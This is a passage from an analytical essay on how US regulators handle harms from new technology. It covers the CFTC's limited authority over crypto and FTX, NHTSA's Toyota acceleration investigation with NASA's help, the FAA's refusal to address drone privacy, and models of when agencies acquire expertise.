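A federal judge considered the CFTC's authority over crypto in 2018, after the commission sued Patrick McDonnell of Staten Island and his company, Coin Drop Markets, for allegedly deceiving people who paid them for virtual currency and advice on trading it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Federal Judge Opens Door to CFTC to Regulate Virtual Currency* (2018), the judge, Jack Weinstein, held that the CFTC could pursue fraud that did not directly involve futures or other derivatives. The National Law Review traces this power to a section of the Commodity Exchange Act that covers fraud and manipulation in the spot market, where people buy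 and receive the asset itself. Levi and Gim (2018) note in *Federal Judge Rules Virtual Currencies Are Commodities Under the Commodity Exchange Act* that Weinstein described the authority as "concurrent" with that of other agencies and courts, and as lasting until Congress clarified the matter, which it still has not done eight years later.

Another court soon read "commodity" more broadly in a case about a token called My Big Coin. According to LexBlog, the ruling extended the CFTC's enforcement authority beyond fraud in the bitcoin spot market.

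Exchanges drew the commission further into crypto in December 2017, when CME and two others certified new bitcoin contracts, among them the first bitcoin futures. They used the same procedure that Kalshi later used for football contracts. Rostin Behnam, then a commissioner, warned that the bitcoin contracts would give the agency a firmer interest in an underlying market that was "nascent, opaque, and unregulated".

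### Power that arrives after the fraud

The CFTC now had full authority over bitcoin derivatives and very little over bitcoin itself. The table compares how its rules protected two hypothetical customers in 2022. Dana bought a bitcoin future on a registered exchange. Eli bought a bitcoin on an ordinary crypto exchange and left it there for safekeeping, as many people do.

| What could go wrong | Dana's registered exchange and its clearing house | Eli's spot exchange |
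|---|---|---|
| The company spends customers' money or coins | Must keep them separate from its own | No CFTC rule |
| The company runs short of money | Must have enough to cover a year's operating costs | No CFTC rule |
| The company trades against its own customers | Must follow conflict-of-interest rules | No CFTC rule |
| Somebody lies to customers or rigs the price | The CFTC can inspect records and sue | The CFTC can sue, usually after a tip |
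| The price of bitcoin falls | No protection | No protection |

Eli's exchange probably had state money transmitter licences, the kind a wire-transfer company needs, and it had to register with the Treasury as a precaution against money laundering. Neither requirement did much to stop it from gambling with his bitcoin.

Behnam, by then the CFTC's chairman, testified that the agency had brought more than 60 cases involving digital assets since 2014, with penalties of just over $820 million (Behnam, 2022, *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*). Such cases made up more than a fifth of its 82 enforcement actions in the 2022 fiscal year, a large share for an agency whose main business was futures and swaps. But spot-market cases began with a whistleblower or a referral, so the count depends on what people reported, and Behnam thought the cases covered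 only a fraction of the fraud. A senator cited Federal Trade Commission figures to him showing that more than 46,000 people had reported losing over $1 billion in total to crypto scams since the start of 2021.

### FTX and LedgerX

FTX was a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, at its peak the third largest in the world by volume. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. FTX lent Alameda its customers' deposits, and Alameda made reckless bets with them. Much of Alameda's apparent wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had invented, so the value of the security for the loans depended on people's confidence in FTX. When reports of this emerged in late 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX didn't have it. According to Schulp's *Crypto Crash*, the company and about 130 related entities filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Senator Amy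 Klobuchar put the shortfall at $8 billion.

LedgerX was one of the few parts of FTX that did not file for bankruptcy. It was a small derivatives exchange and clearing house that had been registered with the CFTC since 2017 and that FTX's American arm had bought in 2021. CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate, hold enough money to cover a year's operating costs, and have an outside accountant audit its digital assets. CFTC staff also checked directly with the firms that held the assets. All the customers' money was where it should have been, and LedgerX reportedly held more cash than all the bankrupt FTX companies combined. Behnam told the senators that this was an example of regulation working.

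The rules also kept LedgerX separate from the rest of the group, so FTX could not take LedgerX customers' money. But they did not let the CFTC see into the rest of FTX. *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024), the transcript of the Senate Agriculture Committee's hearing, records that Behnam and his team had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in fourteen months. FTX wanted a wider licence for LedgerX, so that customers could trade with borrowed money and deal with the clearing house directly instead of through a broker. Behnam said that the law obliged him to consider the application, that his staff had reached no decision, and that the agency had received no tips about FTX. He also said he had no legal authority to ask about the companies that turned out to be insolvent.

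The CFTC met ten times with a man who was misusing his customers' deposits, which looks bad for a regulator, but it could examine only the accounts that were in good order.

### Missing power or missing expertise?

At FTX, the CFTC mostly lacked legal power rather than expertise. Stealing customers' deposits is one of the oldest frauds in finance. The CFTC had rules against it and staff who knew how to check for it, and the rules had worked at a subsidiary of the same group. The CFTC's staff would have understood FTX's books but had no right to inspect them, whereas the bureau's engineers did not know how to assess the recordings sent out by the talking toy bear in the first section.

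The comparison makes the CFTC look slightly better than it should. LedgerX dealt in contracts that customers paid for in full, a much simpler business than a worldwide exchange that lends. CFTC supervision also doesn't always protect deposits. In 2011 MF Global, a futures broker under the commission's authority, used customers' money to cover its own cash shortfalls and collapsed with about $1.6 billion of it missing, though the customers eventually got it back.

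It's also unclear whether a wider American law would have reached FTX. According to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*, Behnam thought his agency could have prevented the collapse if FTX had registered as an exchange. Markets Media quotes a lawyer for the Blockchain Association, an industry group, who doubted that the bill then before Congress could have regulated a company in the Bahamas. Behnam's claim depends on FTX having registered, but it kept its main exchange abroad. About 2% of that exchange's customers were American, and some of those Americans apparently got in by disguising their location. A new law would have covered the group's American spot exchange, though.

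Expertise mattered more for other harms. Thieves can steal cryptocurrency, unlike wheat futures, by breaking into computer systems. A hacking group backed by North Korea took more than $600 million in one raid in March 2022. When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked what crypto platforms would need that other exchanges didn't, Behnam named cybersecurity and the safekeeping of digital assets. He didn't know whether the CFTC had the expertise to stop customers from disguising their location.

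Buyers of a token such as FTT need a different kind of information: who controls it, how many tokens insiders hold and why it should be worth anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to disclose this kind of information since the 1930s. Behnam thought FTT was probably a security, which would put it under the SEC.

### Dividing crypto with the SEC

The SEC regulates securities such as shares and bonds, as well as investment contracts, in which people put money into a venture and expect to profit from the work of whoever runs it. Bitcoin has no company behind it, and the SEC has accepted that it is a commodity. Start-ups sell thousands of other tokens to raise money, and these look much more like shares.

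Under President Biden, the SEC sued many crypto companies for selling unregistered securities. Companies complained that its chairman, Gary Gensler, formerly of the CFTC, told them to register but gave them no workable way to do it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a radical change under President Trump, who appointed Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, as chairman. In February 2025 the agency dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American exchange, although the law had not changed.

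Congress has tried to fix the boundary more than once. The Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a 2022 bill that never became law, would have let the CFTC supervise spot trading in tokens that are not securities. It came from the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC because the agency began with farm futures. Senator John Boozman, a sponsor, argued that a market in wheat, oil or bitcoin is a commodity market and needs a commodity regulator. The committee's chairwoman, Debbie Stabenow, argued more modestly that no single financial regulator had the expertise or authority for the whole industry, and said the bill would take no authority from the SEC.

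The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, was a larger attempt. According to a summary of the bill, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a token's regulator would depend on how developed its blockchain was. Suppose a start-up sells tokens to pay for a file-storage network. Buyers depend on the founders' honesty and competence, much as shareholders do, so the SEC would oversee the token. If thousands of independent computers later run the network and the founders no longer control it, the network would count as "mature" and its token would pass to the CFTC. The rule tries to match each agency to the harm it understands. The SEC would require disclosure while there is somebody to make it, and the CFTC would supervise the market afterwards. But founders would have a strong incentive to appear less in control than they were.

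The House passed a crypto bill by a wide margin in July 2025. NPR reports that it would have given the CFTC most of the control, although the CFTC is much smaller than the SEC. A year later, PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) found that Congress had largely agreed on how to divide crypto between the two agencies. The remaining disputes were over ethics rules and stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

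On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the Clarity Act, short of the 60 votes needed. According to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026), all the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it. Opponents thought the rules were too lenient and the safeguards too few. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether senators wanted the CFTC in charge.

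### What the CFTC is trying without Congress

Three weeks later the CFTC set out a plan based on a power it already had. Since 2010 federal law has let it regulate sales of commodities to ordinary customers who trade with borrowed money, even in the spot market. If a customer puts down $2,000 and borrows $8,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin, a 20% fall in the price wipes out their stake. Congress gave the CFTC authority over these trades because they closely resemble futures.

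*US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules* (Lang and Shakil, 2026) describes a new category of exchange, the "crypto asset market", for platforms that offer such trades. An exchange could opt in and follow one set of federal rules instead of relying mainly on state licences. It would need controls against manipulation and "proof of reserves", meaning evidence that it holds the coins it owes. Customers would trade through registered brokers, the arrangement that FTX had asked the CFTC to waive for LedgerX.

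These rules address the FTX problem fairly directly, though proof of reserves is weaker than it sounds. An exchange that owes customers 1,000 coins but has only 900 could borrow 100 on the day of the check. The test works if it is unannounced and also covers what the company owes.

The bigger limitation is that the power covers only trades made with borrowed money. Eli paid for his bitcoin in full, so it doesn't cover his purchase. His exchange could apparently come under the new federal rules only if it also offered customers the riskier option of trading with borrowed money. Lang and Shakil note that only Congress can give the commission authority over ordinary spot markets.

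The plan is also at an early stage. Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* describes it as a request for feedback. Two weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *CFTC Weighs Retail Crypto Margin Rules With Exchange Role Unsettled* (2026) reported that exchange registration and protections for customers' assets were still under consideration. The commission is taking comments until 14 December. In November, Selig said that large derivatives exchanges might add spot crypto trading under a federal framework, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026).

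### Did the industry choose its regulator?

NPR reports that critics say crypto companies wanted the CFTC in charge because it would scrutinize them less. The companies deny this. Before the Senate vote, Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase said people should want crypto regulated whether they love it or hate it.

There are reasonable arguments for preferring the CFTC to the SEC. The SEC's rules are designed for companies with earnings and directors to report, and bitcoin has neither. The CFTC mostly sets broad principles, such as keeping customers' funds safe, and lets exchanges work out how to meet them, which suits a technology that changes quickly. Behnam pointed out that in the 2008 financial crisis the futures markets could locate and return customers' money. He also told the senators that his agency had written more than 60 rules for the swaps market in about three years after Dodd-Frank, so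 it had taken on a large new field before.

The critics' best argument is probably that the CFTC is too small. In 2022 its budget was $320 million, which it had to request from Congress each year, while the SEC drew most of its money from fees on the markets it regulates. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how much the proposed fees on crypto companies would raise, Behnam gave no figure. He said that if the bill passed, the agency would work out what it needed and Congress would set the amount. The CFTC has since lost staff and taken on sports contracts, so it would now start from a weaker position.

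The CFTC is also more used to overseeing professionals. Its markets have traditionally served grain companies, banks and trading firms, which can generally protect their own interests. Stockbrokers who advise ordinary people must recommend investments in the customer's best interest. Behnam agreed that crypto customers needed a similar rule, but the SEC has far more experience enforcing one.

Behnam rejected the label of "soft-touch regulator" and cited $2.5 billion in penalties in a single year. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it is harder to give now that the number of CFTC cases has fallen so sharply since the change of administration. The SEC has also become friendlier to crypto, so a company choosing purely on leniency, which had a clear reason to prefer the CFTC in 2022, has much less reason today. It might still want Congress to write its choice of regulator into law before the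 next SEC chairman arrives, because a law would outlast the current chairman.

Bankman-Fried backed the 2022 bill, and Blockworks found donations linked to him or FTX in the campaign records of Boozman and John Thune, another sponsor. Durbin, who had doubts about the bill, found that he had received one too. Yet according to Behnam, the bill would have outlawed what FTX was doing. Perhaps Bankman-Fried expected to influence the details, or valued the respectability of a federal licence more than he feared an inspection. He may also have expected his main exchange to stay offshore.

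FTX's conduct shows a weakness in any scheme that companies can opt into. The company persistently sought the CFTC's approval for LedgerX, where a licence would bring in new business, but kept the exchange that was losing its customers' money out of the commission's reach.

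## What have agencies done when a new machine's harms lay outside their field?

The CFTC had the knowledge to examine FTX but not the power. In 2010, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects in cars and can order recalls, had the power to investigate the software in Toyota cars but no software engineers to do it, so it borrowed some from NASA. Two years later, campaigners asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, to protect people's privacy from drones carrying cameras, and the FAA answered that privacy was not a safety matter.

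### Complaints that NHTSA could not assess

In older cars a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. Toyota replaced the linkage in the 2002 Camry with sensors, wiring and software. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) counted about 2,600 complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas between January 2000 and January 2010. By 2004 NHTSA had calculated that speed-related complaints about the Camry had risen by 400% with the electronic throttle.

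That year NHTSA opened its only investigation of the electronics of the decade. Three weeks later the lead investigator narrowed it to exclude long episodes in which drivers said the brakes had not worked, which removed 27 of the 37 complaints that had prompted it. The agency excluded them because brakes work separately from the throttle and can overpower the engine, so if a driver reports that both failed at once and the brakes later pass a test, the driver probably pressed the wrong pedal. But this assumed driver error in most of the cases NHTSA was supposed to be investigating. In one excluded complaint, a Camry driver described crossing three lanes of an interstate, hitting the concrete median and looking down to find a foot squarely on the brake.

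The investigator had also emailed Toyota before a technical briefing to say, "I'm not very knowledgeable on this system." NHTSA could have hired outside specialists but did not, and it closed the case in under five months.

In August 2009, a Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing people, after a floor mat trapped its accelerator. Over the next few months, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals. Many complaints involved neither problem, and members of Congress asked whether software was to blame. NHTSA officials told one congressional committee's staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told another committee that the agency had 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, according to WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. Both statements could be true,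 but an engineer with some electrical expertise can't necessarily check a car company's code.

### What NASA tested

NHTSA enlisted NASA in March 2010. It also commissioned the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study electronics across the car industry. Automotive Fleet reported that the two studies were expected to cost about $3 million, including the purchase of cars whose owners had complained.

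NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) sets out a narrow question. The engineers looked for a fault that could open the throttle wide without the driver and leave no fault code, the record a car stores when it detects a problem. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry, and they:

- ran automated checking tools over more than 280,000 lines of software
- simulated electrical faults on test benches and in cars
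- exposed six complainants' cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification, which made some engines slow or stall but none speed up
- took apart a faulty pedal and found that a "tin whisker", a tiny metal crystal, had caused a short circuit between its two sensors.

The engineers thought two things could in theory cause a dangerous surge. One was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal that together imitated a foot pressing down. The whisker showed that one such fault could happen, but the second would have to occur with a precise resistance and at the right moment. Near misses would have left fault codes in many cars, and warranty records showed no such pattern. The other was a software failure that the car's monitoring system did not detect. They found no path in the code that led to such a failure.

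They also went through the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA had received about all makes of car since 2000. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, almost a third of them in Toyotas. Complaints did not consistently rise when Toyota fitted electronic throttles to a model, but they did rise after publicity. This weakens the 400% figure for the Camry, but publicity about the recalls doesn't explain that figure, since NHTSA produced it five years before they made the news.

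NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large surges, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the findings in February 2011, LaHood said that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause. He was treating the engineers' failure to find an electronic cause as proof that none existed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that often criticises NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to work out how the conclusions had been reached.

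### The code in court

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2007 crash in a 2005 Camry that had killed one woman and seriously injured another. The plaintiffs' software expert was Michael Barr, whose team had spent about eighteen months with Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, which Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, presented to the court, dispute several facts on which NASA had relied:

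| What NASA understood | What Barr said he found |
|---|---|
| The software kept backup copies of its critical data | Some critical data had no backup, including the target throttle angle |
| The main processor's memory corrected its own errors | It had no such protection |
| The stack, a working area of memory, was 41% full at most | It could be 94% full, before counting some code that could use more |

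He also said that NASA never received the code for the separate chip that monitored the main processor, and that Toyota had no copy either. But NASA said it had unrestricted access to the source code.

Barr's theory was that corrupted memory could stop one of the 24 programs, or "tasks", running on the main processor. One of them, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle angle and ran most of the safety checks, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open and the checks meant to catch this would stop too. His side tested this by deliberately stopping the task in a moving car. In one test the car passed 90 mph and kept accelerating for about 30 seconds, and the remaining safeguard did not act until the driver's foot came fully off the brake.

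The jury found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million in compensation, according to the Cars.com article *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*. Toyota settled before the jury set punitive damages (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

The next year a Corolla owner cited Barr in asking NHTSA to investigate low-speed surges. The agency refused in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015), which went through the theory point by point. Barr had not identified the bug that caused the crash, and nobody had made a Toyota surge this way without stopping the task artificially. When testers did stop the task, pressing or releasing the brake normally cut the engine's power. Drivers whose cars had this fault should have reported accelerators that did nothing and engines that died when they braked, but the agency found no such pattern.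 Most complaints described a car leaping forward in a parking space, which the theory does not explain.

Barr answered the second point by arguing that no test programme could cover every case. If each of 24 tasks can be running or stopped, there are 2²⁴ combinations, or more than 16 million, before counting what the car is doing at the time. NHTSA replied that this made the theory impossible to check, and that in its other investigations of faulty control systems someone had always reproduced the fault.

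Both sides had a point about testing. NASA estimated that drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. NHTSA's testers drove the Corolla for more than 2,000 miles without a surge, which would prove almost nothing about a fault that rare. The drive was better evidence about this particular car, because its owner said it had surged several times.

The agency was probably right about the parking-space crashes, which made up most of the complaints. Data recorders from crashed Corollas generally supported its view that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal or braked too late. That doesn't settle what happened in Oklahoma, where witnesses described an alert driver using the brakes. Barr's criticisms of the code also give fair reason to doubt how much NASA could have known. Borrowed experts depend on what the company gives them, and an agency that had known the system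 better might have noticed that the monitoring chip's code was missing.

NHTSA worded its next refusal, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (Federal Register, 2016), more carefully than LaHood had. It turned down a Lexus owner's request for a software recall but stated that the denial was not a finding that no defect existed.

### What NHTSA built afterwards

In the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the National Academies' committee thought NHTSA had been justified in closing the Toyota investigation, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA. Electronic throttles were simple and mature compared with the electronics to come, and software faults, unlike a snapped cable, may leave no physical trace.

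The committee thought it unrealistic to expect NHTSA to employ every kind of specialist. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts whom the agency could consult on rules, research and investigations, rather than a large staff of software engineers. It also wanted a review of what the defects office would need, and a long-term plan. It said there was little sense in urging NHTSA to hire more engineers until the agency had decided what they were for. The advice is reasonable, but a panel that meets occasionally can't read code or notice an odd pattern in this month's complaints.

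NHTSA set up a research division for electronic systems in 2012, and Congress told it that year to form an internal council on vehicle electronics and software. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gave it the kind of evidence it had lacked with Toyota, though it loosened the order in 2025. It also created a small office for automated vehicles. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 4% of the agency's staff, and the cuts hit that office particularly hard. A small office can lose most of its expertise in one round of dismissals, even when the agency barely shrinks.

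### The FAA and drones

In February 2012, Congress told the FAA to plan for bringing civilian drones safely into the national airspace by September 2015. The FAA knew a great deal about collisions and crashes. But a drone can fly safely and still film someone in their garden, which worried many people at least as much as crashes did.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, petitioned the FAA in March 2012 to write privacy rules for drones, with the support of more than a hundred organisations and experts. The FAA refused in November 2014. It said the matter was "not an immediate safety concern", but that it would consider the group's comments when it wrote its rule for small drones. In the draft rule, published three months later, the FAA put privacy outside the rule's scope.

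EPIC sued in 2015. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in May 2016 because EPIC had missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the refusal and the rule was still a draft. The FAA issued the final rule in June, again without privacy protections, and EPIC sued again. In June 2018 the same court dismissed the second case because EPIC had not shown that the rule injured it or its members. By then, no court had decided whether the 2012 law required the FAA to deal with privacy.

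The FAA's position had some merit. It had never regulated cameras on aeroplanes or helicopters except where they affected flight, and its inspectors have no special knowledge of surveillance. A camera on a drone is also the same kind of intrusion as one on a neighbour's roof. But the agency had not treated privacy as wholly beyond its powers, since in 2013 it required the operators of its six drone test sites to publish privacy policies and review them every year.

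Other bodies took up parts of the problem. In 2015 President Obama told federal agencies to review how they used information from their own drones. He also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to bring together companies and campaigners, who produced voluntary best practices in May 2016. States passed their own laws. In 2013 Florida required police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, and two years later it restricted how private drone operators could film people on private property. California extended its invasion-of-privacy law to cover drones that enter the airspace above someone's land.

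In 2018, Congress gave a small role in drone privacy to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If a business that flies drones breaks its own privacy policy, the law treats that as a deceptive practice. This does nothing about hobbyists, or about businesses whose policies promise very little.

The FAA's authority could also block local privacy rules, even though the agency had declined to protect privacy itself. Newton, Massachusetts, banned drones from flying below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. The FAA generally requires small drones to stay below 400 feet, so the two rules together left operators almost nowhere to fly. In 2017 a federal judge struck down the ban because it conflicted with federal law.

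### Borrowing or declining

Once NHTSA decided to borrow expertise from NASA, the work went quickly. NASA's study took about ten months, while the FAA took 32 months to refuse a petition. But NHTSA had been receiving complaints for a decade and had investigated the electronics once, in 2004. Most of the delay came before it asked NASA for help, since an agency without specialists may not recognise when it needs them.

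The two studies together also cost $3 million, far less than the $48.8 million in penalties that Toyota paid in 2010 for acting too slowly on several recalls. Declining took the FAA little beyond its lawyers' time, but states, campaigners and the Commerce Department then had to work on the problem themselves.

The Toyota owners got an imperfect answer, but it came with published reasons that Barr could examine and attack. The FAA never told people worried about drones how serious the harm was or what might reduce it. Their protection now depends on the state they live in, much as it does for gamblers.

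The two agencies were also in different legal positions. A car that accelerates by itself is plainly a safety defect, so NHTSA's standard already covered the harm and the agency lacked only knowledge. The FAA could have borrowed privacy specialists from the FTC, but it did not believe it could act on their advice. Congress could have settled whether the FAA had that authority with one sentence in 2012.

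The clearest difference is who remained responsible. NHTSA still had to answer the Corolla owner's petition in 2015 and the Lexus owner's in 2016, and it will have to answer the next one. Someone who finds a drone over their garden can complain to the FAA if it is flying dangerously. If it is only filming, they may have a claim under state law, but no federal agency is responsible for the problem as a whole.

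## Does an agency learn a field once it has authority over it?

NHTSA had authority over the electronics in Toyota's cars for the whole decade in which it struggled to assess them, but it set up a research division for such systems only after Congress and the press had taken up the crashes. It did eventually learn something. If agencies usually do, most mismatches between legal reach and expertise will close by themselves, and the public only has to put up with the delay. Scholars of bureaucracy have given good reasons to expect this, but also to expect that an agency will neglect a new field indefinitely.

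### Why officials might learn

Much regulatory knowledge, such as how an agency's record system works or the fine points of its rules, has little value to private employers. An official who spends years acquiring it risks losing the job or having superiors use the work to support a policy the official opposes. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked what could make that risk worth taking in a civil service that offers few bonuses.

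Their model has a legislature and an official and runs for two periods. The official may be a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature can't tell which. The legislature decides how much freedom the official has to make policy. The official decides whether to do the work of becoming an expert, makes policy, and then either stays or takes a better-paid job elsewhere. Slackers never do the work and always leave. Zealots may learn and stay if the legislature rewards expertise with more freedom to make policy, which only zealots value.

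Suppose, to use invented numbers, that learning a field takes an official 10 units of effort. Making decisions with that knowledge, instead of guessing, is worth 7 to her in the first period. In the second, when she has more freedom, being the person who decides is worth 9, but she gives up 3 in pay by staying. If she is sure of keeping her job, she gains 7 + 9 − 3 = 13, more than 10, so she learns. If she has only a 40% chance of keeping it, she expects 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.4, so she doesn't learn. Gailmard and Patty conclude that job security, which many people regard as a source of government waste, is an important part of what makes officials learn.

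A legislature that gives an agency freedom to make policy gets what Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", meaning experts who use that freedom partly to pursue their own views. The alternative is an agency of clerks who know little and carry out instructions. A legislature may sensibly prefer the clerks if the subject involves little uncertainty, or if the experts' views are very different from its own.

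Gailmard and Patty's model concerns officials who join an agency to work on its subject, and they don't consider what happens when the legislature gives the same staff a different subject. But they point out that people who work at environmental or workplace safety agencies are unusually concerned about those subjects. Presumably people who made careers at the CFTC cared about derivatives markets, and few of them joined because they were worried about compulsive gambling. An agency given a new subject may have to recruit people who care about it before its new authority produces any expertise.

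### When is research worth the trouble?

Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011) applies similar reasoning to public decisions more generally. One example, borrowed from the economist Gordon Tullock, is a judge who can settle a hard case quickly or spend much longer getting it right. The judge gives up the extra time, but nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Even conscientious officials will therefore tend to do too little research.

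In Stephenson's account, an official compares the result they expect from deciding now with the result they expect after further study. Broad authority makes study more attractive, because the official can act on whatever they find. Stephenson suggests that wide powers may be partly a cause of agencies' expertise, whereas lawyers usually treat that expertise as the reason Congress grants the powers.

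He illustrates the incentive with an agency considering a pollution rule. The benefit is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and the agency puts the cost at 40. If it decides without research, it adopts the rule and gains 10 on average. If it first finds out the true benefit, it adopts the rule only when the benefit is above 40 and gains 18 on average, so the research is worth 8. Suppose Congress adds procedures that cost the agency another 10 whenever it adopts a rule. Without research, the agency now expects to gain nothing whether or not it adopts the rule. With research it still gains 12.5 on average, so the research is worth 12.5. If the procedures cost 20, the value of research falls back to 8, because the agency is then fairly confident that it shouldn't adopt the rule.

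Research, then, is most useful to an agency that can't tell which way to decide. Stephenson concludes that a regulator who must either ban a product or leave it alone has more reason to find out how dangerous it is than one who can settle for a licensing scheme. Congress might therefore get a better-informed agency by ruling out licensing, but the agency then couldn't choose licensing even when it was the best policy.

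The same reasoning may explain how a regulator can hold authority over a product for years without studying it. NHTSA's investigators were fairly sure most of the Toyota drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, so they had little reason to think studying the software would change their decision. Stephenson also thinks requiring strong evidence before an agency acts can push it to do research. But this works only on an agency that wants to act, since one that doesn't can skip the research.

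### Neglecting the second job

The official in Gailmard and Patty's model has a single subject to learn, but most real agencies have several. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) gives the example of the National Park Service, which must both protect the parks and accommodate the visitors who drive through them. The FDA must review new drugs both carefully and quickly.

Biber borrows his theory from economists who study employees with more than one task. Suppose a worker's pay depends on her results in four tasks. If doing the first makes the other three harder, she has a reason to avoid it. If her employer also can't measure the first task accurately, hard work on it may go unrewarded, which gives her even more reason to spend her time on the others. Biber predicts that agencies will likewise neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals they can measure more easily.

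This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has undue influence over them. An agency could find better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will, because an agency needs committed staff to do anything well, and both its history and its staff's professional training favour the main goal.

The CFTC's position with sports contracts is close to the one Biber describes. It can count fraud cases and the money it recovers, but it has no count of customers who lost their rent money on fair bets. Limits on betting would also reduce trading, and the commission wants a large national market.

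Congress has some remedies, but all of them have drawbacks. Biber suggests that Congress could make the difficult decisions itself, split the agency, or order it to develop ways to measure progress on the neglected goal. It could also have a second agency monitor the first. The second agency might only comment on decisions, or it might be able to block them, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when another agency's plans threaten an endangered species. Stronger supervision protects the neglected goal better but leads to more lawsuits.

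### One condition for both arguments

One simple condition can hold both arguments. It is the present author's simplification, and none of the three articles contains it. An agency learns about a harm only if

p × w × V > c

where p is the share of the harm that its tools can reach, w is the weight of that harm in its mission, V is the value of getting the policy right, and c is the cost of learning. Both p and w run from 0 to 1. Gailmard and Patty's argument enters through p, because knowledge is worth little to officials who can't use it, and Biber's enters through w. Stephenson's pollution example shows what V depends on, since getting the policy right is worth more when the agency would otherwise be guessing.

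The table sets V at 100 and c at 20.

| The agency's position | p | w | p × w × V | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full powers over a harm that is a minor concern | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | No |
| Full powers over a harm that matters more to it | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | Yes |
| Hardly any power over its central concern | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No |

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a very low value of the other. The agency in the top row already has all the power it needs, so extra powers from Congress wouldn't make it learn. It would learn only if it cared more (w above 0.2) or if learning became easier (a lower c). If another body lent it specialists and c fell from 20 to 8, it would learn even with w at 0.1.

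The FDA's experience with tobacco is a reasonably good example of an agency learning a field after gaining authority over it. In 2009 Congress created a centre at the agency devoted entirely to the harm from tobacco, with its own legal standard, and the agency went on to judge evidence about how smokers switch products and how teenagers start using them. But its investigators had already learned a great deal about nicotine in the 1990s, while the agency was trying to claim authority over tobacco, so expertise can also come before authority.

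For the CFTC and gambling, both p and w are low. The commission could ban a sports contract, but it has no obvious power to keep an exclusion list, and it regards the contracts as derivatives. The condition implies that it will learn little about addiction and will focus on broker-style protections, as it did in its December 2026 proposal.

NHTSA is a hard case for the condition. Unintended acceleration was within its powers and central to its mission, so it should have learned early, but it did not. The condition can still explain the delay, because the agency thought it already knew the answer (a low V) and had few if any software specialists (a high c). Public alarm later raised V, and NASA's help lowered c. But nobody can measure the four quantities in advance, so someone who knows how a case turned out can usually find values that fit. The condition is more useful for asking what is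 holding an agency back than for predicting what it will do.

It also treats p as fixed, although agencies partly choose it. The FAA decided that its powers didn't cover drone privacy, and the CFTC reads its public-interest test narrowly. An agency that doesn't want to learn a field can interpret its powers narrowly enough that it has no reason to.

Political direction causes more trouble. An agency can learn a field thoroughly and still not act, as happened with the FDA's nicotine rule. Its policy can also change abruptly when a president appoints a new chairman, as the CFTC's reversal on sports contracts suggests.

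Capture is another problem, because V doesn't specify who benefits from getting the policy right. A captured agency might learn a lot about what a new product's makers need and what would slow them down, but very little about the people the product harms.

### How agencies with several duties perform

The best test would follow agencies before and after Congress gave them a new field, and compare them with similar agencies that got nothing new. The nearest evidence only compares different agencies. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) uses the White House budget office's ratings of nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. It combines the scores for results into one figure out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, 38 of which regulated and also did something else, such as handing out grants or providing services.

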